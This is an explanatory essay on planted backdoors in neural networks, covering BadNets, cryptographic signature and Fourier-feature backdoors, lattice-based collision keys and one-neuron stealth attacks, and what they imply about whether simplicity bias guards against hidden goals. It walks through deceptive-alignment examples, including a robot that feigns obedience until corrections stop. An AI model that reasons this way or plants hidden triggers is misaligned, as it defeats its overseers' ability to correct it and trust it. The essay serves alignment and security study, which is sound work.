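# What cheaply planted backdoors show about the complexity of hidden behavior in neural networks

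## What is a planted backdoor, and what is it supposed to show about hidden goals?

A backdoor in a neural network is a change that alters the model's output on certain rare inputs and barely affects it on ordinary ones. The first examples in deep learning date from 2017, and for some years backdoors were studied as a computer security problem, since a company that downloads a model or pays a contractor to train one wants to know that nobody has tampered with it. They have since drawn attention from AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. If someone can hide a second behavior in a network by changing very little, then a network with a hidden goal may be hardly more complex than one without. In that case, the common view that training finds simple solutions would give little reason to expect it to avoid hidden goals.

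### What training leaves open

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, averaged over a set of examples. Inputs outside that set don't affect the loss, so the network's behavior on them is a by-product of its architecture, its random starting weights and the patterns it learned from the examples.

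Clean data are untampered inputs from the distribution on which a network's makers train and test it. Off-distribution behavior is what the network does on inputs that never or almost never appear in its training data.

Networks that perform almost identically on clean data can perform quite differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a standard image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 0.759 with a standard deviation of 0.001. On strongly pixelated versions, the average fell to 0.197 and the standard deviation rose to 0.024. Some copies handled pixelation noticeably better than others, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy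 on pixelated ones.

The same team trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images. Two had nearly identical calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) on the four camera types in the training data, but plainly different calibration on a fifth type that was not in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out clean data.

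*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that started from different seeds and measured how far their predictions diverged on each token (a word or piece of a word). The models came to agree sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones. So training data constrain a network's behavior less as they become scarcer.

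### Trigger and payload

Nobody designed those disagreements. Someone who plants a backdoor uses the same freedom on purpose.

In the classic example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, but to answer with the next digit when a small bright patch appears in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. The network reads a patched 3 as a 4. The patch is the trigger, the input or feature of an input that activates the backdoor. The shifted answer is the payload, the behavior that the trigger activates.

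On average, an honestly trained network of the same design misread 0.50% of clean images, and the backdoored one misread 0.48%. On images with the patch, the backdoored network gave the wrong answer the attackers had chosen more than 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues point out that testing on clean data alone cannot reveal the attack.

They repeated the experiment on American traffic signs, using a yellow square the size of a sticky note as the trigger. Average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network classified about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

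Security researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers, both defined in the survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Benign accuracy is how often the tampered model is right on clean inputs. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. An attacker wants both to be high.

The digit experiment bears on complexity because the backdoor added no parameters to the network. Gu and colleagues describe an obvious way to build a backdoored digit reader: run two networks side by side, one that labels digits correctly and one that shifts the labels, and add a third that looks for the patch and picks between them. That design would need far more parameters than the original network. But the customer fixes the architecture in advance, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into the existing network. Gu and colleagues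 managed to do this, and they found filters in the backdoored network's first layer that seemed to do nothing except detect the patch.

### From backdoors to hidden goals

The worry about hidden goals starts from the same gap between what training checks and what a network might do. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which shaped much of the later debate, considers trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Training selects such a network by its outputs and has no direct access to the objective behind them.

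*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) illustrates this with a lamp. In the training environment, pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that aims for light and one that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Selection favors neither system, because they act identically. This is true even though the delay in principle distinguishes the two objectives, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. In a room where the lamp also has a wall switch, the two systems may act differently.

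The benign goal is the objective the designers intended. A hidden goal is a second objective that produces the same behavior in training but different behavior on some inputs outside training. The button-presser has a hidden goal by accident, and it behaves well in training without any reasoning about training.

Deceptive alignment is the more troubling case, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue a hidden goal later. The same paper works through a toy version on a three-by-three grid. The designers reward a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the designers correct the robot only after each of the first two. Suppose the robot knows all this. If it goes to B in the first episode, the correction replaces its objective with theirs, and it reaches B only once. If it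 goes to A in the first two episodes, no correction follows, and it can go to B in the remaining three. By its own objective, the robot's best plan is therefore to look obedient while corrections are still possible. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on the theory of alignment, treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor whose trigger is a clue that training is over.

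A more hopeful argument is based on simplicity. Large networks could fit their training data in countless ways, most of them useless on new inputs, yet trained networks usually do well on new inputs of the same kind. A common explanation is that training favors simple functions, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* cites evidence that it does so even without an explicit penalty on complexity. A network that behaves differently outside training seems to need extra machinery to produce the second behavior and to detect when to switch. If the bias toward simplicity is strong enough, training should produce a network without that machinery.

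Some people who accept the premise don't draw the hopeful conclusion. One of the two characters in *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* argues that simplicity favors hidden goals. The character reasons that nearly any long-term objective gives a model a reason to behave well in training, so only one of these objectives has to be simpler than the one the designers intended, which may be quite complicated. Joe Carlsmith, who examined this reasoning in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), thinks the advantage is real but probably very small. The argument from backdoors doesn't require hidden goals to be simpler, and it can hold even if the hidden goal is very slightly more complex than the benign one.

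### Three meanings of complexity

Whether a difference is tiny depends on what one counts, and the literature counts at least three things.

The most obvious measure of complexity is the number of parameters the network uses for a given job, or the number someone has to add or change to alter its behavior. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, prefers a version of this measure because parameters are a limited resource in training. If a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free, training can use them elsewhere to lower the loss further. The total number of parameters is a poor guide, though, because people can often delete a large part of a trained network's weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, and lose little accuracy.

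Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program or code that specifies a function. For a neural network, this means ignoring the weights and asking how long a program would be if a programmer rewrote what the network does. For the digit reader, the backdoor adds something like one line: if the corner is bright, move the answer up by one. The length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, since a program in one language can begin with a translator for another. Theorists usually ignore that constant, but Carlsmith is not sure they can here. His caution seems fair when the quantity of interest is a small difference in length between two long programs.

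The learning coefficient takes more explaining. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, neural networks among them, in which many different parameter settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighborhood of a single trained network. Take a network whose weights sit at a minimum of the loss. Choose a small tolerance ε and collect all nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and for small ε it follows the law

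V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so plenty of weight settings remain acceptable even under a strict tolerance. In that sense the solution is less complex.

Two networks with a single parameter w show how the exponent arises.

- Let the loss be w². It stays below ε as long as w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
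- Let the loss be w⁴. The interval now has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

At ε = 0.0001, the acceptable settings form an interval of length 0.02 for the quadratic loss and 0.2 for the quartic one. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 16 shrinks the quadratic interval to a quarter of its length and the quartic interval only to half. If a small tolerance is halved, locating an acceptable setting takes λ more bits, which is half a bit for the quadratic loss and a quarter of a bit for the quartic one.

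With d parameters and a loss that curves upward in every direction, λ is d/2, and one is back at counting parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the same rule for any minimum at which the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has full rank. Neural networks are not like that. Many directions in weight space change the loss very slowly or not at all, and λ can fall far below d/2. Lau and colleagues give a case with two parameters: the loss w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1, and the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4. (In general the law also carries a factor in the logarithm of ε, which matters less than the exponent.)

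Two features of the definition matter for planted backdoors. First, the loss is an average over a particular data distribution, so λ can change when the distribution does, even if the network stays the same. Second, λ describes only how fast the volume shrinks. It leaves out the constant c, which may differ greatly between two networks with the same λ.

Some evidence suggests that training favors low values of λ. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier under various settings and estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Practitioners use all three partly because they improve results on new data.

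The three measures can disagree about the same backdoor. In the digit reader, the backdoor adds no parameters, but retraining may well have changed every weight. The description gets about a line longer, and it isn't obvious from λ's definition how λ changes.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument from planted backdoors to hidden goals runs as follows.

1. Almost any behavior on rare inputs can be added to a network cheaply, with its behavior on clean data nearly unchanged.
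2. A hidden goal is behavior of that kind. It matches the benign goal throughout training and departs from it only on some inputs outside.
3. The measure in which such additions are cheap is the measure that training favors when it favors simple solutions.
4. So a network with a hidden goal pays almost no penalty for it, and simplicity gives little protection.

To evaluate step 1, we need to look at specific constructions and measure how many parameters the cryptographic backdoors add, how small a change to the weights is enough to plant a backdoor in a real network, and how many bits a single exception adds to a description.

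Step 2 is open to question because a hidden goal may take more to add to a network than a backdoor does. Whoever plants a backdoor picks the trigger and the payload in advance, and both can be simple, such as a bright patch for the trigger and a shifted digit for the payload. A goal has to guide behavior in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

The three meanings of complexity matter at step 3 because a backdoor could take few bits to specify while training responds to something else. Carlsmith warns against calling a solution simple just because it is probable, which makes this step look easier than it is. Under that usage, training favors simple solutions by definition, and nothing follows about parameters or program length. The substantive questions are whether ordinary training, with no attacker, would ever find a hidden goal, how a planted backdoor should affect the learning coefficient,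 and whether measurements around trained weights have detected such backdoors in practice.

The doubts about the other three steps also apply to step 4, which can be tested separately by training a fresh network on a suspect model's answers to clean inputs. If the new network learns the original behavior but not the backdoor, then learning offers some protection even where exceptions are easy to plant.

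## How do cryptographic backdoors work, and how many parameters do they add?

Anyone could have found the backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted by brightening the right corner of a digit image. Cryptography can hide a backdoor so well that finding it is as hard as forging a digital signature or solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives exact definitions of a hidden backdoor and proves that some constructions meet them.

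The running example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but it has no comparable way to learn whether the firm can get any application approved by changing a few of the application's least significant bits.

### What counts as undetectable

In the 2022 definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first replaces the honest training procedure and returns a classifier and a secret key. The second takes the key and any input, and returns a nearby input (for instance, one that differs in only a few coordinates) to which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

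An examiner is given a classifier produced by either the honest training procedure or the tampered one, and has to work out which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner does noticeably better than guessing. "Efficient" and "noticeably" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which the trainer can raise for more security. An examiner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage over guessing is too small to notice if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n.

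The strength of the guarantee depends on what the examiner can see. A black-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden from an examiner who can submit inputs and look at the outputs. A white-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the complete description of the classifier, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version for an examiner who sees only averages such as the expected loss, which is roughly the position of a customer reading a benchmark score.

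Both of the stronger guarantees imply that the tampered classifier is about as accurate on clean data as an honestly trained one. If it made noticeably more mistakes, an examiner could catch it by measuring the error rate.

Non-replicability is a separate property. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many triggering inputs, even ones made from originals the observer chose, gives her no noticeable help in making a new one. The definition compares her with someone who has only the classifier, because most classifiers have adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the classifier errs) even without a backdoor, and she may find some of those without any help.

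This type of backdoor lets the holder of a key, and no one else, turn any input into an adversarial example. This makes it hard to certify that a classifier has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guarantees that its classifiers have none. If the method admits an undetectable backdoor, there is a tampered version of the classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the original.

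### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that uses no cryptography. It adds a small checksum to the network, which tests whether the signs of the input's coordinates follow a secret pattern of n bits. Any given input passes by chance with probability 2^−n, which for n = 128 is about 3 × 10^−39. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input pass by changing the signs of at most n + 1 coordinates, one of which determines the network's answer. The network behaves as before on inputs that fail the test.

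This already works as a backdoor, but anyone who reads the network's weights can find the secret pattern. A large enough set of triggering inputs also reveals it.

A digital signature removes that weakness. The owner of a private signing key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public verification key. Without the signing key, producing a valid signature on a new message is computationally infeasible, even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many other messages.

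The backdoored classifier treats every input as a message followed by a candidate signature. Write the input as (w, y, σ), where w is most of the input, y is a single bit and σ is the part in the place of the signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The trigger is a valid signature, and the payload is whichever answer the bit y selects. The network contains only the verification key, while the trainer keeps the signing key, which is the backdoor key.

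The backdoor is hidden because the two classifiers can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key means forging a signature, which the scheme's security rules out for any efficient algorithm. An examiner who only submits inputs will therefore get the original classifier's answer every time, except with negligible probability. Non-replicability follows similarly, since a new triggering input would contain a new forgery.

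Even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original, because the weights contain only the public key. This is weaker than white-box undetectability, since a person who reads the network may well notice a signature verifier running alongside the classifier and conclude that there is a backdoor, though she still can't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some signature schemes would give networks that look fairly natural, but they have no proof that such a network would pass inspection.

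The theorem holds for every training procedure as long as one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a weak assumption, since most of modern cryptography relies on at least that much.

Further training usually leaves the check unchanged. The check returns "not valid" on every input that anyone without the key can produce, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, and their gradient is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the more general result that any network of threshold units can be rebuilt as three copies of itself that take a majority vote. Changing any single weight then never changes the output, so the gradient is zero for every loss function. That protection roughly triples the size of the network, whereas the signature check needs no extra parameters to be protected.

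Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a signature check alongside standard ResNet image classifiers. They hid a short message and its signature in an image's pixels, too faintly to see. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 color images, the clean network labeled 92.26% of ordinary test images correctly. The backdoored network's accuracy was 0.80% when the images carried a valid signature in the right place. On ImageNet, which has larger images, the figures were 80.11% and 1.03%. A single misplaced pixel kept the backdoor from firing, and the network then did as well as the clean one.

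Their design gives up some of the theorem's protection. The signature covers only a short text and the image's correct label. Judging from the description, it appears that someone who had seen one image that triggers the backdoor could copy its hidden stamp onto another. In the 2022 construction, the signature covers everything else in the input, so a copied signature would not work on a different input.

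### How large is the check?

The signature check uses the input but not the classifier's internals, so replacing the classifier with one a thousand times larger would not change the check. Its size depends on the security level, because longer keys require more arithmetic, and on the length of the signed message, because verification usually starts by hashing the message into a short fingerprint.

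The backdoor need not make the network much deeper either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding the signature check to a network of depth d gives a network of depth max(c, d) for some constant c. For certain signature schemes built on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), c is 4. In the general version of the result, the signature includes a record of every verification step, and the network checks all the steps at once. This keeps the check shallow, but the input has to be long enough to hold the record.

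The input must be large enough to hold the signature. Ngo and colleagues used two signature schemes. Ed25519, which is widely used, has 64-byte (512-bit) signatures. Dilithium2, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, has 2,420-byte signatures, or about 19,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 color values, so it can't hold a Dilithium2 signature at one hidden bit per value.

Ngo and colleagues report running time, not parameter counts. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature hidden in the image made the smallest network, ResNet-18, run up to 25.8 times slower than its clean version. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks. Most of the extra time goes to this extraction, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how many parameters a network would need to do the verification in its own weights.

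Checking a Dilithium2 signature would take around 13 million parameters, by a rough estimate from the scheme's published design. Verification multiplies by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, which is about a million weights as a network layer. For a short message, it also runs the core scrambling step of its hash function about ten times, and each run takes roughly 150,000 logic gates. In a network of threshold units, an AND gate takes three parameters and an exclusive-or gate takes nine, so the ten runs take about 11.5 million. Some smaller pieces account for the rest.

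Each additional 136 bytes of message adds about 1.15 million parameters. Signing a whole 224-by-224 color image, which has 150,528 one-byte values, would bring the total to about 1.3 billion.

| Network | Parameters | Estimated cost, short message | Estimated cost, 150,528-byte message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 110% of the network | 110 times the network |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 22% | 21 times the network |
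| Language model of GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 0.007% | 0.7% |

These estimates could be off by a factor of several in either direction. A signature scheme chosen for the purpose might need fewer parameters, while carrying intermediate values through many layers would add more.

The share of parameters that the signature backdoor adds depends on the size of the network. It is negligible in a large language model, but in a small image classifier the signature check can have more parameters than the classifier itself. The non-cryptographic checksum needs far fewer, perhaps 33,000 for a 32-by-32 color image and 128 secret bits, or about 0.3% of ResNet-18. Most of the parameters that the signature backdoor adds to a small network are therefore there to protect against people who read its weights or collect its triggering inputs, and very few are needed for the backdoor itself.

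The estimate covers almost only the trigger, because the payload in the 2022 construction is one bit that the input supplies. A complicated payload would need additional parameters.

In an ordinary network, the check is large next to ResNet-18 by parameter count, but its description length, the length of a program that generates it, is small. Nearly all of those 13 million parameters repeat a few small patterns, because a hash function does the same scrambling over and over. A network that could reuse its weights in a loop would need far fewer parameters.

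### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues have another construction that adds no parameters at all. It works for a particular way of training, known as random Fourier features, in which the network has one hidden layer and training never touches the weights leading into it. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each hidden unit multiplies the input x by a vector of random weights gᵢ, adds a random shift bᵢ, and takes the cosine of the result. The honest procedure draws the entries of gᵢ from a normal distribution. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ.

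The tampered procedure runs the same algorithm on the same data with the same number of units. The only difference is that it draws its random vectors gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction s, which is the backdoor key. The product ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus one half.

Adding s to an input shifts the angle inside each hidden unit's cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half, which flips the cosine's sign. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 3.5, for example, the angle shifts by three and a half turns. Every term of the sum changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. Inputs for which the sum is almost exactly zero could be exceptions, so the proof assumes that the trained classifier's sum keeps some minimum distance from zero.

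The trainer can make the key small. For inputs with d coordinates and any whole number c, the key can have only d^(1/c) nonzero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)). With 10,000 coordinates and c = 2, the key changes 100 coordinates and moves the input a total distance of 20. With c = 4, it changes 10 coordinates.

The proof that no one can see the regularity in the weights relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The problem gives you many random points in a high-dimensional space, each with a number between 0 and 1 attached. The task is to tell whether the numbers are pure noise or whether each is nearly the fractional part of the point's position along a secret direction. Earlier work showed that an efficient method for this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. Cryptographers believe that no such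 algorithm exists, and much of the cryptography designed to survive quantum computers depends on this assumption.

Suppose an efficient algorithm could tell tampered networks from untampered ones. Then we could use it to solve the hard problem of telling normal vectors from secretly regular ones. Given a batch of either kind, we would use the vectors as the hidden weights, train the output weights as usual, and run the algorithm on the network. If it detected tampering, we would know the vectors were secretly regular. The same argument applies to any test based on a quantity that can be computed efficiently from the weights, including LLC estimates.

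Even with the training data and proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on exactly that data, an examiner cannot rule out a backdoor unless someone also verifies that the random numbers used in training were properly generated.

One limit of this result is that the backdoor is highly replicable. Every trigger adds the same vector to the input, so anyone who sees one triggering input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. The construction also covers only networks with one hidden layer and untrained hidden weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. It relies on a different hardness assumption, but its network also has a single random hidden layer. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive if gradient descent then adjusted all the weights,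 as it does in nearly every network in use.

### Hiding the check itself

The signature backdoor works in any classifier but shows up in the weights, while the Fourier-feature backdoor is invisible but needs an unusual kind of network. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues combined the wide reach of the first with the invisibility of the second using obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing while its code reveals as little as possible about how. (Paul Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation for a backdoor that responds to a single input.) The Kalavasis construction covers a class of neural networks and language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out two problems with it: the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use, and the honest networks also have to contain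 obfuscated circuits. Because of the second problem, a backdoor can appear to add no parameters when the clean network used for comparison already contains a large obfuscated circuit.

More recent work from 2026 carries this kind of computational hiding over to image classifiers that someone has already trained.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing power would not reveal

The guarantees so far hold only against examiners with limited time, since an unlimited search could find the secret direction in a Fourier-feature network. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a class of deep networks whose tampered and honest versions are statistically close. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two random processes give to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, then however long a test of the weights runs, its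 probability of flagging a tampered network is at most 0.01 higher than its probability of flagging an honest one.

The networks have to meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the n input numbers by a random matrix A, with entries from a normal distribution, to produce a much smaller number m of outputs, and training must leave A unchanged. There can be any number of later layers, and training can change them, but they must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

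The key in the 2026 construction also unlocks a different behavior. A Fourier-feature key makes the network give different answers to two similar inputs. The 2026 key is a vector z of plus and minus ones for which A·z is almost zero. Adding z to an input x changes every coordinate but barely changes the first layer's output, so the network gives practically the same answer for x and x + z, a pair called a collision. A trainer who can produce collisions at will could, for example, make a recognition system confuse two things it should distinguish.

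By the theorem, the total variation distance between tampered and honest networks is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For a first layer that maps a million numbers to 100, that is about 1%. The theorem also shows that, under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm without the key can find collisions nearly as close as the key holder can. The ratio between the closest collisions each can find grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

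The figure √(m/n) is close to the best possible for this construction, because tampering slightly lowers the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. Fixing A·z near zero removes one degree of freedom from each of the m rows, which lowers the sum, normally about mn, by about m on average. For a million inputs and 100 outputs, that is a shortfall of 100 in a sum of 100 million, whose ordinary random variation is about 14,000. Anyone can compute the sum, but it is very weak evidence of tampering. The examiner's advantage still isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, because it shrinks only like a power of n. The Fourier-feature guarantee limits the advantage to a far smaller value, but only for efficient examiners.

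Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier can identify the type of garment with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. After planting a key, they could alter a picture of an ankle boot so that the network placed it far closer to the original than it placed another boot. They present this as a proof of concept, which seems right, because the first layer takes 784 numbers to 256. That makes √(m/n) about 0.57, and a total variation distance of that size would guarantee very little.

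A second experiment compared the planted key with vectors an outsider could find. For a matrix A that takes 100 numbers to 10, the planted vector z gave A·z a length of about 1.6 × 10^−10. The best of three search methods found a vector that gave 0.03. A standard statistical test on rows of a backdoored matrix also found no sign that the entries weren't normally distributed. The paper calls this strong evidence of normality, but failing to find a deviation with one general-purpose test is weaker evidence than that.

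### Added, or already there?

The tampered matrix can be so close to an honest one only because honest matrices also have vectors like z. In a first layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 50, a typical vector of plus and minus ones gives outputs of around 30 in size. The chance that a given vector makes all 50 outputs smaller than 0.00006 is about 10^−291. But there are 2^1000 vectors of plus and minus ones, or about 10^301, so on average some ten billion of them should qualify. An honest matrix therefore has many collisions, but the best efficient method known for finding them gets the outputs down to only about 7, give or take a constant factor.

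Bogdanov and colleagues note that every network that meets their conditions contains collisions that no efficient algorithm can find, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Their proof that tampered matrices are distributed almost like honest ones depends on this. Tampering makes a matrix more likely in proportion to how many suitable vectors it has, and nearly all honest matrices have about the same number.

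One objection to using this result as evidence that hidden behavior adds little complexity is that the trainer has planted only knowledge of a collision, and the network had others like it anyway. If a hidden behavior adds no complexity because every clean network already has it, that tells us little about how much complexity it takes to add one that clean networks lack. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for the key that fits this reading. Whoever trained the network could reveal z, or prove knowledge of it, as evidence of having trained it. Checking the claim takes two queries to the network.

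The strange behavior in these networks is an accident of geometry. Nobody chose which inputs collide, and the collisions don't add up to anything like an objective. The result fits better with the differences between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues measured, where clean training leaves much off-distribution behavior undecided, than with a designer planting a chosen behavior in a network. I think it is still true that if training returns networks with a strange behavior as readily as networks without it, simplicity gives no protection against that behavior, however it got there. For this class of networks, that is a theorem.

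In the experiment with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the trainer does add something. Honest matrices of that shape have vectors that bring the outputs down to about 0.01, and not much lower. A vector that brings them down to 10^−10 would essentially never occur by chance. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee therefore doesn't apply. They think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the addition, but they haven't proved it.

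The Fourier-feature backdoor is a mixed case. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in those networks than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had presented the small size of the changes as an advantage over natural adversarial examples, but by this argument it isn't one. For any single input, then, the backdoor gives its owner nothing that an outsider couldn't get.

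The shared key is new, though. A clean network almost certainly has no single vector that flips every hidden unit at once. Such a vector would have to satisfy one condition for each hidden unit, but there are more hidden units than input coordinates, and at most d^(1/c) of the vector's entries can be adjusted. The tampered network therefore contains a structure that clean ones lack. This structure adds no parameters and is mostly a convenience for its owner.

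Ordinary classifiers don't verify signatures, so the signature backdoor clearly adds both the signature check and the behavior it triggers. Among these constructions, it is also the only one that lets the trainer start with an ordinary classifier and choose the payload freely, and the only one whose added weights can be counted.

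## How small a change is enough to plant a backdoor in a real network?

Most of the parameters in a signature check only protect the backdoor from outsiders, so an attacker who just has to pass a test on clean data can use far fewer. Researchers have measured the change needed by how much of a trained network they had to alter, or by how many tampered examples they had to mix into the training data.

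### One neuron

Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) found in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* that one neuron was enough to plant a backdoor, with no retraining. They either added the neuron to the network or put it in place of one that the network hardly used. The attacker could then get a chosen answer on one trigger input, with no visible change in the network's outputs on a secret test set that its owner used to check it.

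The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of n numbers, its latent representation, which we can picture as an arrow in n-dimensional space. The planted neuron outputs a positive number only for inputs whose arrow points roughly the same way as the trigger's. It outputs zero for all other inputs, so the network's answers to them stay the same.

In one of the team's set-ups, a test input can set off the neuron only if its direction is within about 72.5 degrees of the trigger's, meaning the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.3. In three dimensions, about 35% of all directions are that close, but in 200 dimensions, fewer than one in 100,000 are, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

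The attacker picks the trigger's direction at random, so the argument works for any test set whose arrows are no longer than a known limit. With M test inputs, the chance that at least one of them sets off the neuron is at most M times the chance for one. If the trigger lands exactly where the attacker wants it, this gives

P(unnoticed) ≥ 1 − M · [Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2))] · (1 − c²)^((n−1)/2) / c

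where c is the cosine threshold (0.3 in the example) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The factor that matters most is (1 − c²)^((n−1)/2). It shrinks exponentially as n grows, while a larger test set only multiplies the risk by M. The formula gives these values for c = 0.3:

| Latent dimensions | Chance that one test input sets off the neuron, at most | Guaranteed chance of passing a test on 2,500 inputs |
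|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 800 | none |
| 200 | 1 in 126,000 | 98% |
| 400 | 1 in 2.2 billion | 99.9999% |

An earlier bound, 1 − M · 2^−n, gave no guarantee for M = 2,500 test inputs in n = 10 dimensions, since 2^10 is only 1,024. The newer bound reaches 99% in the same case if the neuron responds only to vectors very close to the trigger's (c = 0.95), which requires larger weights.

The theorem's weak point is that the attacker has to find a real input whose arrow points almost exactly in the chosen direction. With 200 dimensions and 2,500 test inputs, the guarantee is 95.6% if the arrow misses by up to 1% of its length and 10.5% if it misses by up to 5%. At 10% there is no guarantee. A second theorem, which also assumes that the test inputs are spread out in the latent space, guarantees 88.6% at 10%.

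Tyukin and colleagues tried the method 20 times on a network that labeled 87.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. In 13 attempts, the added neuron stayed at zero on all 1,000 images in the secret test set. In the other seven, it responded to some of them. These failures may have occurred because the effective dimension was far lower than 128. Only about nine of the 128 latent numbers were nonzero for a typical image.

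Results were better on a network that reads handwritten digits and has 200 latent numbers. Adding a neuron left the network's answers on about 2,500 secret images unchanged in all 20 attempts, and replacing one did so in 17 of 20. Each replaced neuron has 200 incoming weights, a threshold and ten outgoing weights, 211 numbers in all.

Replacing a neuron works because trained networks contain redundant neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, removing any one of 85 neurons in a late layer of 128 changed no answers on the secret images. The team also trained 100 digit-recognition networks at each of several layer widths and removed the neuron with the weakest outgoing weights from each. The answers stayed the same in over 90% of the networks with 400 neurons in that layer, and in over 60% of those with ten.

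When one of these attempts succeeds, test accuracy doesn't change and the trigger always works, but the trigger is a single image. Gu and colleagues' bright patch, by contrast, worked on nearly any digit, and other small edits to trained networks have triggers that are just as general.

### The last layer, and then one bit

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) planted backdoors in face recognition networks. As Bogdanov and colleagues describe it, changing the final layer of a trained network is enough to stop it from recognizing a chosen person. The trigger is the person's face, so it works across many different photographs without anyone adding a mark to them. The network already had to tell faces apart to do its job.

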